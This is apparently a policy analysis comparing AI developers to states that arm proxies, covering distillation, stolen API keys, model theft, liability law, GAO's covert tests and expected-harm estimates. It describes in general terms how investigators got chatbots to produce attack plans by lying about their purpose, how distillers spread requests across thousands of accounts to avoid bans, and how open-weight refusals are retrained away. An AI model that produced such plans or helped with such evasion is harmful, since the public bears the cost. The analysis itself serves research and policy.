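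The provider can ban the accounts, but it has trouble finding all of them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, few enough to look like an ordinary customer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A ban also doesn't remove the answers a laboratory has already collected or the student model it trained on them.

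The student model learns to solve the problems in the collected exchanges, but Claude's safeguards don't carry over, and the student's developer decides what it refuses. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distilled models helped people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. A provider therefore can't keep a dangerous ability from spreading just by filtering questions about it.

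Filters still help somewhat against distillation. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect material on hacking from Claude Fable, whose cyber safeguards are stricter than those of older models. It eventually gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distill the Mythos models that it withholds from the general public. Restricting access seems to work better against distillation than against theft, because a thief doesn't need an account.

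GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at hacking. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers the model's safeguards weak. The timing fits distillation as the source of the skill but doesn't prove it. Zhipu had made its own practice problems from public records of software flaws, and it could have trained the model on those without another model's outputs. If distillation explains much of the progress of open models, they should fall further behind closed models once providers get better at blocking it.

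Distillation mainly benefits AI developers, because a militia has no use for a hundred million exchanges with a model. But most of the laboratories accused of distillation publish the weights of at least some of their models. Capabilities copied from a hosted model can therefore end up in a downloadable model whose refusals anyone can remove.

### Using somebody else's account

Criminals can use a model without copying it by stealing another customer's access. Companies connect their software to a hosted model with a key, a long password that identifies the customer to bill. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang stole such a key during their break-ins and used it with Claude for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another case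 went from one stolen password to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The provider can completely cut off access through a stolen key, because the thief never gets a copy of the model. Until then, the thief faces the same safeguards as the real customer. If Anthropic reserves its strongest biological capabilities for vetted users, as it proposes, a vetted laboratory's key will be worth far more to a thief than an ordinary one.

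Resellers offer something similar without a break-in. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people the provider would turn away. The grant application that Claude drafted on smallpox-related viruses came through one of these services, which mixed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic would have learned little about any one of them from the name on the account or its pattern of use.

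Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers, so some people used Claude without knowing it. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with China's army, sent surveillance data about an individual to an American company this way. Anthropic can now require users it finds suspicious to prove who they are, but that check identifies only the account holder, who may be passing on other people's requests.

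### When a government steals first

A government that steals a restricted model may want it only for itself, but the copy can still spread further. The government's choice affects some steps in that spread much more than others.

| Step | Does the government choose to arm a group? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| It steals the weights | No | The developer's security |
| It gives the copy to a proxy | Yes | Fear of retaliation and of losing control |
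| An insider or a second thief takes the copy | No | The government's own security |
| Its companies learn from the copy and publish a model | No | Fear of exposing the theft |

The reasons for restraint that Lieber and Press describe apply directly only when a state gives the model to a proxy. Stealing it is espionage, which states commit constantly and with few consequences. A state also has less reason for restraint when it gives away stolen weights than when it gives away its own model. If police find the model on a group's computer and recognise it, they will trace it to the company that built it, but the file may contain nothing that identifies the government that stole it. To identify that government, investigators would have to rely on its contacts with the group.

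A government that steals a model may fail to keep it secret, even though a leak would end its advantage and might reveal the theft. The US National Security Agency had a secret tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. In April 2017, a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Within about ten weeks, other attackers had used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, and the United States blamed it on North Korea. A threat to retaliate against states that deliberately supply such tools would not have prevented this, because the agency hadn't chosen to supply EternalBlue to anyone.

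Khan's designs went through a similar chain, from a European company to a government and then to other governments, but they moved much more slowly. Libya got its centrifuges about two decades after he left the Netherlands, and much of the equipment stayed in its packing crates because the country had too few trained scientists. The designs also seem not to have reached terrorists. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, told PBS that several sources indicated al-Qaeda had never received help from the network, though two other Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in August 2001. A stolen model would spread faster than centrifuges because the buyer needs only a copy and enough computing power, and can learn a good deal about how to use the model from the model itself.

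Each additional government that steals a copy also adds to the risk of a leak, even if none of them would ever arm a group on purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that each government holding a copy has a 10 percent chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then 10 percent with one holder and 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent, with five.

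A leak adds most to the danger before developers publish an equally capable open model. If that takes seven months, the chance of a leak before then is about 6 percent with one holder and 26 percent with five. If it takes five years, the chance is 41 percent even with one holder. An agreement to hold back open models would therefore make it more important to protect closed models from theft.

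## Is an AI developer like a state that arms a group?

An AI developer chooses to supply people when it opens a chatbot to the public or publishes a model's weights, and it can expect a few of them to want to hurt others. It makes no such choice when a thief steals a model. Iran likewise chooses to ship rockets to Hezbollah, and other governments blame it for that. Five features make the blame reasonable: Iran knows who gets the rockets, it chose Hezbollah, it shares much of Hezbollah's aim, it can stop the shipments, and other states can punish it.

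| Feature | State arming a proxy | Company with a hosted model | Company that publishes weights | Company closely tied to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the recipient | Yes, often for years | Knows an account, seldom the person behind it | No | Sometimes, if the government tells it |
| Chooses the recipient | Yes | Only by turning people away | No | The government may choose |
| Shares the recipient's aim | At least in part | No | No | Only if the government does |
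| Can stop supplying | Yes, by withholding the next shipment | Yes, once it notices | No, except for later versions | Yes for a hosted model, perhaps on the government's orders |
| Can be punished | Yes, by other states | Yes, up to bankruptcy | Yes, but it may have few customers to lose | Yes, unless the government protects it |

An event in June 2026 illustrates two of the entries for hosted models. The US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Anthropic could cut off its customers without knowing who they were, and far faster than Iran could recover a rocket it had supplied.

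The comparison between an AI developer and a state that arms a group fails on intent and choice. Iran wants Hezbollah to fight, whereas an AI company gains nothing when a customer plants a bomb. Lieber and Press's argument about deterrence concerns a leader who gives up a plan when he considers the consequences. A company has no such plan, so the threat of punishment can only make it more careful.

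The comparison works much better for continuing supply. A hosted service resembles a flow of ammunition, since it lasts only as long as the supplier allows. When a militia opens an account under a false name, the company is like any ordinary seller that doesn't know who its customer is. If its staff later work out who the customer is and leave the account open, the company has in effect chosen to keep supplying the militia, and it differs from a state sponsor only in that it doesn't share the militia's aim.

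A company that publishes weights has no such moment, because it can't withdraw what people have downloaded. Hosting companies, which many customers pay to run open models for them, may still be able to intervene. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, calls for extending legal obligations along the supply chain to these hosts. Such obligations would help against a group that rents its computing power, but not against one that runs the model on its own machine.

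A developer's ties to a government complicate the comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese company DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so its description is not neutral. Even if the description is accurate, DeepSeek's open release is not a state transfer.

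Restricted models are different because the US government can dictate who may use them, as the Commerce Department's order shows. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes American officials limiting the best models to select groups of trusted partners. A government that can name those partners could in principle name a militia, and the company would then be supplying the group on the state's behalf, though nobody has documented such a case.

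Close ties can also make a company harder to punish. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that AI companies see the government as both a customer and a regulator. The dependence is probably mutual, since officials who rely on a company's models for intelligence work have a reason not to ruin it.

### When the service does the work

States send armed groups military advisers as well as weapons. An adviser can train fighters, repair equipment and plan operations for as long as he stays. AI services increasingly resemble the adviser more than the weapon. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Claude Code did a software engineer's job in the Houthis' rocket project.

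Kevin Walsh directs technology audits at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. He told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026) that a chatbot can plan your holiday, while an AI agent could one day book it. In cyberattacks, he said, agents are already "doing the thing".

In some ways this makes the supplier more responsible. An arms dealer doesn't see what happens to a rifle after the sale, but an engineer who works on a project for months learns a lot about it, and a provider's records contain everything its model did for a customer. However, a customer can split a project into sessions that each reveal little to the model, as the Yemeni cell did, whereas a human engineer would remember last week's task and talk to colleagues. The company then holds all the evidence, but nobody has put it together.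 How responsible the company is depends on how thoroughly one expects it to check its records.

Control also works differently. Soviet advisers in Egypt took their orders from Moscow, whereas a hosted model follows the developer's general rules but gets its particular tasks from the customer. The developer is more like an employment agency that sends an engineer to a client it has barely checked. The agency doesn't share the client's aims, but if it learned that the engineer was building a bomb, people would expect it to call him back at once and probably to tell the police.

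Recalling the engineer also does more good than cancelling an arms shipment, because the client loses the skill its project depends on. The client still keeps whatever the engineer has finished, as the Yemeni cell kept its simulation tools. A client that has downloaded a model keeps the skill too, and can run as many copies of the model as its computers can handle.

### Can the companies control what they supply?

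GAO tested this in the spring of 2026, when its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The agency released its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators identified the four most-used platforms, then randomly assigned two to planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to planning an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform refused at first, but the investigators got round the refusals and had a plan from each in under 12 hours.

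The two bombing plans named a hotel and a convention centre in major cities. A bomb squad commander looked at the instructions for one device and told GAO it would detonate. The grid plans, one with a drone and one with firearms, had more mistakes. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that investigators who checked the plans on site found roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still called the plans largely viable, but said an attack's success would depend on more than the information in them.

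FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Walsh's conclusion that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". He is right about the answers. The companies still control access, but the test suggests that they can act too late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. A state that stops supplying rockets still denies its proxy future shipments, but closing an account after the customer has read the plan prevents much less, unless the customer needs further help.

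All four companies replied, and some of their objections are good. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But it pointed out that GAO hadn't compared the results with what a person could do without AI, so the test didn't measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet GAO claimed in its report that the chatbots did in hours what "could have taken weeks or months". Without the comparison, this is only an estimate. GAO also wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet.

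OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from others. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A novice might have done this less well. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

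Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. It added that it moderates accounts differently, and that paid American accounts like the investigators' have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. That is probably true on average, but a company may know little about who is using an account, and a terrorist with a paid American account would also be classed as lower risk.

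Four tests, one per platform, can't show how often safeguards fail. If safeguards stopped half of all attempts by people this skilled and patient, all four tests would still get past them one time in 16. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support ranking the platforms.

Other tests do show differences between companies. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and CNN set up accounts as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of ten popular chatbots would help, and that only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. Claude was also one of the four that GAO got past a few months later, so a model that responds well to a troubled teenager can still fail against a professional who spends a day on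 it.

Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a developer who uses all the available safeguards on a hosted model, including filters and user monitoring, can make it very but not perfectly secure. If he is right, a company's ability to stop misuse depends heavily on how much it is willing to spend. GAO's results suggest that none of the four had reached that level of security by the spring, at least for bombs and power lines, which receive less attention than biological weapons.

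### What a company stands to lose

A state gains from arming a proxy only if *B > p × C*, meaning that the attack is worth more to the state than the expected punishment. Applying this inequality directly to a company gives a trivial result. One terrorist customer would bring in perhaps a few thousand dollars a year in subscription fees, so no rational company would knowingly accept him.

The decision a company really faces is how much to spend on safeguards. Let *K* be the yearly cost of a safeguard, including the customers it annoys by refusing harmless requests. Let *d* be the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Now *p* is the chance that somebody traces the catastrophe to the model and makes the company pay, and *C* is what the company then loses. The safeguard is worth buying if

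*d × p × C > K*

Safeguards are a recurring cost because attackers keep finding new methods. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) stressed that safeguards need continuous development and that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

The loss *C* has three parts. The first is compensation to victims. The second is lost business, since customers such as banks may avoid a chatbot that helped someone bomb a hotel. The third is regulation. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to unpredictable and heavy-handed rules, such as export controls, compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. Those rules would burden careful companies as well as the careless one. A developer with a fifth of the market bears roughly a fifth of that burden, whoever caused the disaster, so it has too little reason to be careful and a good reason to want binding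 rules for its rivals.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, whatever the three parts add up to. Its shareholders lose only their investment, whereas a dictator who loses a war may lose his life. If the company owes more than it is worth, the victims go without the rest of their compensation. The following example uses invented figures and counts only compensation. A catastrophe does $200 billion of damage, *p* is 0.5, and the safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents one catastrophe in a thousand years.

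| Who decides | Most it can lose | Expected saving per year | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up worth $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 million | No |
| Company worth $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| Company worth $500 billion | $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Society as a whole | $200 billion | $200 million | Yes |

Better attribution wouldn't help much here. Even if investigators always traced the attack and courts always made the company pay, the safeguard would save the $20 billion company $20 million a year, which is still less than it costs. The severity of retaliation deterred an ordinary dictator even when tracing was unlikely, but bankruptcy limits how severe the penalty for a company can be. The problem is worst for small developers and for start-ups about to run out of money, which are in the same position as a regime that expects to fall anyway.

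Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. American law already requires nuclear power stations to carry it. An insurer would charge a careless developer more, so the developer would pay for part of the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. Insurers would struggle to set the price, however, because they rely on records of past losses and there has been no AI-enabled catastrophe.

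Companies don't act only on such calculations. Many of their employees care about safety for its own sake, and executives don't want to be responsible for a massacre. But a company under pressure from competitors will find it easier to act on these motives if the law requires its rivals to pay for the same safeguards.

### When is a state responsible for a group it supplies?

International law treats supplying a group separately from what the group then does. In the 1980s the United States trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that arming and training them had broken the bans on using force and on intervening in another country. But it didn't hold the United States responsible for the contras' own atrocities. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations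 in which the contras committed them, and paying for most of a group's equipment doesn't prove that.

Two other findings in the same judgment resemble the difference between a chatbot that gives advice and an agent that does the work. The court found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing a manual on psychological operations that the CIA had written for the contras, but it didn't treat any violations that followed as American acts. People in American pay had also laid mines in Nicaragua's harbours under the supervision of American agents, and the court treated this as the United States' own conduct. The United States was fully responsible for the mining because it directed the work, whereas the customer usually directs a hosted AI agent.

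These rules bind governments, not companies. Under Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, a company's conduct counts as a state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership or subsidies alone aren't enough. To hold China responsible for misuse of a DeepSeek model, for example, a victim would have to show that officials had directed the particular conduct.

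Article 16 of the same text covers complicity. A state is responsible for helping another state break international law if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend to make the wrongful act easier. The article would apply to a government that lent an AI system to an ally for an illegal attack. It doesn't apply to help given to an armed group or by a company, because neither is a state.

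Governments can also be responsible for failing to control private suppliers. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which captured or destroyed dozens of merchant ships. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1872 that Britain hadn't used "due diligence" to prevent this and ordered it to pay $15.5 million. Because the ships were supplied by private builders for profit and not by the British government, the case is a better precedent for an AI company and its home government than the *Nicaragua* judgment. The precedent is limited because Britain and the United States had agreed on the standard by treaty before the arbitration, and no such treaty exists for AI models.

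The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. The resolution bars all states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts. States must also control related materials, a term that includes technology on national or international control lists.

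A government that knowingly gave a terrorist cell a model for making a biological weapon would clearly break the first rule. It is much less clear whether a government breaks the resolution by letting a company publish such a model. The company supports nobody in particular, and general-purpose models don't fit easily on control lists written for equipment and pathogens. The resolution also covers neither cyberattacks nor ordinary bombs, so it wouldn't apply to any of the plans in GAO's test.

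### When does a general service become complicity?

The main American precedent on ordinary companies and terrorism concerns social media. On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and the Islamic State claimed the attack. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that lets victims sue anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

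In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding an attack means consciously and culpably taking part in it, and that the companies had merely offered the Islamic State what they offered everyone. Their relationship with it was distant and largely indifferent. The Court also found that the relatives hadn't connected the platforms to the Reina attack in particular, and that failing to remove users doesn't amount to helping them unless there is a separate duty to act. It worried that a looser rule would make a phone company liable for every crime arranged by phone.

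Most AI companies would probably win under this test too, since their chatbots are also open to nearly everybody. But Twitter stored and recommended what its users wrote, whereas a chatbot composes the answer itself, so it is harder to call its role passive. The connection to a particular attack may also be much closer, because a chat history can show an attacker working out his plan step by step. The Reina plaintiffs lacked that kind of evidence.

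The Court also suggested that a company might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. A model that gives serious help with a pathogen might fit that description, at least after the company has learned who the customer is, though a chatbot that helps with homework hardly does. The Court confirmed in 2025 that indifference alone isn't enough, when it threw out Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers whose weapons reach the drug cartels.

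European law lets victims claim compensation regardless of what the company knew. The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product, and their liability doesn't shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Victims would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect helped cause the attack. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. That would protect a volunteer who posts a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to attract customers.

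### What the new laws require

Frontier AI laws work differently from these lawsuits, because they impose duties before anything has gone wrong.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Much the same as California | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft |
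| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum fine would be less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any of them. In the example above, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade a developer to buy a $50 million safeguard. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which is a stronger power than fining but works only for hosted models.

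The American laws mainly punish developers for secrecy and broken promises. They don't make a catastrophe itself an offence, so a company that publishes a sensible framework, follows it and reports on time may owe California no penalty, even if attackers used its model to help kill a thousand people. The laws are limited but still useful. A court can use a published framework to see what the company itself thought was necessary, and other developers can learn about an attack from an incident report before attackers try the same method on them.

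Federal rules are mostly voluntary. *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. The article objects that nobody plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's test and is to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, wants to consider requiring more rigorous tests.

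### Is reckless release a kind of negligent supply?

A developer that has no violent aim is not a sponsor, but it can still be negligent. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) studies how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a disaster. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that a person is negligent if he skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the example above, the safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected harm, so all three companies would be negligent if they went without it. The two smaller companies would still save money by skipping it, because neither could pay the full damages.

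Supporters of liability can also argue that misuse is foreseeable. A supplier usually isn't responsible for a crime that someone else commits with its product, but American courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the supplier's conduct careless. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer of the fertiliser in the bomb and lost, partly because the court didn't think the company should have foreseen such a crime. An AI developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee misuse, because leading companies test whether their models can help with weapons and publish the results. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic also warns in its stock market prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity".

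Publishing weights strengthens the case, because a careless release can't be undone. *Guardrails Under Test* raises the question of whether a model with dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails should be released at all. The developer makes that decision, has the test results, and gains money or influence from the model. The people who might die in an attack have no say in the decision. Making the developer pay for the harm would at least connect its decision to the consequences.

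The case against begins with causation, because victims have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less harm, without this particular model. If the information was on the internet, or an equally good model was already public, they will usually lose. The companies' replies to GAO suggest how they would defend themselves. If withholding one more open model when a dozen similar ones are available would prevent almost no harm, releasing it wouldn't be negligent under Hand's rule.

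Liability might also punish developers for testing their models, because a developer that finds a danger has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked can plead ignorance. Levi similarly objected that the negligence doctrine for stolen nuclear material would encourage states to keep quiet. The solution is also similar. Courts can treat a failure to test as negligent in itself, and legislators can prevent prompt incident reports from being used against the companies that make them.

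Many of the best open models come from China. An American court can rule against a Chinese developer but may be unable to collect any money, whereas an American developer would have to pay. If American companies therefore stop publishing weights and everybody downloads Chinese models, the risk of misuse barely falls, and researchers and hospitals depend on a foreign supplier. That is a reason to want common rules between countries, but it is a weak excuse for a company to publish a model more dangerous than any already available.

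Legislators could also limit liability to the worst conduct. SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2026 with OpenAI's support, proposed to protect a developer from liability for the most serious harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a developer that was only careless would still be protected. The bill would give companies certainty and an incentive to publish reports, but it would also remove the pressure to do more than those reports promise, and victims of ordinary carelessness would get no compensation.

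The comparison with a negligent state fits best in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the developer's own tests show that the model gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, no comparable model is public, and the developer releases the model without taking effective precautions that are available. A hosted service comes close if it keeps a customer's account open after its staff have recognised that the customer is pursuing a weapons programme. This also resembles negligent entrustment, the rule about handing a gun to someone you know to be reckless, because the company had reason to distrust a particular customer. A developer that publishes weights entrusts them to nobody in particular, so victims would have to base their claims on ordinary negligence or a product defect.

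## Which route carries most of the risk?

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center published the most direct answer to this question, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

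Casper argues that the developer of a closed model can combine several layers of safeguards, while a developer who publishes the weights has fewer reliable tools to prevent misuse. He says the best refusal training alone usually takes over a million hours of chip time, but retraining an open model to remove its refusals or sharpen a harmful skill costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many attackers wouldn't even have to retrain a model, because a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 uncensored ones. Eleven months earlier, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number at about 7,000.

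Casper also estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, and he expects them to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026. He thinks attackers might not need anything much more powerful to use many AI agents at once in large attacks on infrastructure or companies.

This is good evidence that open models give more people access without safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how many of those people would succeed or how much harm they would do. Casper himself is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, partly because researchers publish less about them.

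### What would prove the prediction wrong?

The prediction fails if the first major attackers get past a well-protected hosted model, steal a company's weights, or receive a restricted model from a government. Somebody has to rate the safeguards before an attack, because any safeguard that failed will look "poor" afterward. *AI Security Leaderboard* offers one way to do this by estimating, for each model and subject, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly every harmful request.

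The prediction could be wrong, even though it covers two large classes of model. Most people use a few popular hosted assistants, and so did most attackers in the public record. If safeguards made no difference, the first major attack would probably involve one of them too.

The nine predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a truck bombing wouldn't test them, even if a chatbot had helped a great deal. Breaking Defense calls on AI companies to treat conventional weapons as about equally important and to hire experts in terrorism. If conventional attacks are likely to come sooner, the first attack to pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries could fall outside the predictions.

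Casper is vaguer about timing. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", which is too loose to test. Many industry insiders have been bolder, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October. They expect a major event within six to 12 months, and planners at the AI companies think a cyberattack is the likeliest kind. Their forecast will have failed if October 2027 passes without one. (It also covers AI agents that escape control, which isn't misuse.)

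Even if Casper is right about the first attack, another route could carry more risk. The first attack will probably come by a route that many people try, but a rarely used route could cause most of the deaths if each attack kills far more people.

### The case for putting governments first

The Belfer Center's prediction concerns terrorism, so it does not cover attacks by governments on their own behalf. An overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, is broader. Its main examples include an extinction-level war fought with AI and terrorists who use AI research to develop superweapons.

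Governments already have most of what small groups lack. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes the 2026 US intelligence assessment, which concludes that China, North Korea and Russia probably maintain the ability to produce and use pathogens and toxins. Governments have also killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. Iraq's government killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and the Syrian government's 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta killed more than 1,400 by the US count.

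Biological weapons are harder to use because a disease can spread back to the attacker's own country. NTI (2025), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says this has been the main deterrent for decades, apart from morality and treaties, and argues that biological AI tools have changed the calculation. That would be a serious change, but a government would have to trust a computer's prediction about an evolving pathogen and could hardly test that prediction on a population. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, still considers states unlikely to use such weapons because they are unwieldy and imprecise. He notes that terrorists and other non-state actors have repeatedly tried to use them, with limited success.

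In the War on the Rocks article *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) thinks AI and robotics will let ever smaller groups use violence more effectively and from a distance. He observes that national security analysts often focus on rivalry between states by default. He expects freely available models to drive many of the risks short of extinction.

### The case that AI changes little

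Other writers doubt that AI calls for a new ranking. CSIS expects a cumulative effect on terrorism, and *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the anticipated threats are based more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new technological risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge. Its two authors have spent years criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe and admit to having no special knowledge of AI, but they are right that a precise figure for catastrophic risk can hide very uncertain assumptions.

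On this view, governments can still do the most damage but seldom choose to, and terrorists still mostly use guns and bombs. The argument's weakness is that it relies on the past record, which wouldn't include a new kind of attack until it happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and they add that analysts haven't thought of many possible catastrophes.

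Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorism, reject both panic and complacency in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They think tools that make attacks easier to plan are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are so decentralised. This is a reason to watch non-state groups more closely, but it doesn't show that they will soon be able to cause a catastrophe.

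### The routes in numbers

Expected harm is the number of attackers multiplied by their chance of getting usable access, their chance of success and the harm if they succeed. The table applies this formula to the first year after a closed model gains a dangerous ability. Every input is illustrative, and the last column gives the findings that limit which values are reasonable.

| Illustrative input | Direct state use | State transfer | Independent attackers, hosted model | Independent attackers, open weights | What constrains it |
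|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 0.02 | 0.002 | 200 | 200 | Halabja and Ghouta; no confirmed transfer; few known AI-assisted plots |
| Chance of usable access | 100% | 100% | 10% | 40% | GAO's tests; the ease of removing refusals; the lag of open models |
| Chance of success | 50% | 25% | 1% | 1% | Aum Shinrikyo's failures; the Boston laboratory trial |
| Deaths per successful attack | 20,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 500 | Past attacks, which say little about the worst case |
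| **Expected deaths per year** | **200** | **10** | **100** | **400** | |

The figure of 0.02 means one government attack every 50 years. Governments have carried out mass chemical attacks somewhat more often, without needing AI. Transfer is ten times rarer in the table because nobody has confirmed a case and because, as Lieber and Press argue, a sponsor would risk ruinous retaliation.

The last two routes involve the same 200 people, so their totals shouldn't be added. Two hundred is probably too high an estimate of how many people want to kill hundreds, since ICCT counted only eleven AI-assisted plots in Europe and North America in well over a year. The open-weights figure is 40 percent because 80 percent of the 200 could run a model without refusals, but if open models lag closed ones by six months, an equally capable one is public for only half of the year.

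The one percent chance of success is the weakest input. In the Boston trial, about one novice in 17 finished the three central tasks, in a laboratory the researchers had equipped for them. One percent is therefore far too high for a typical novice attempting a complete biological attack, though it could be too low for a cyberattack on a weakly protected company.

The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far rules out very little. At the hosted model's illustrative rate of 0.2 successful attacks a year, the chance of four years without a successful attack would be about 45 percent.

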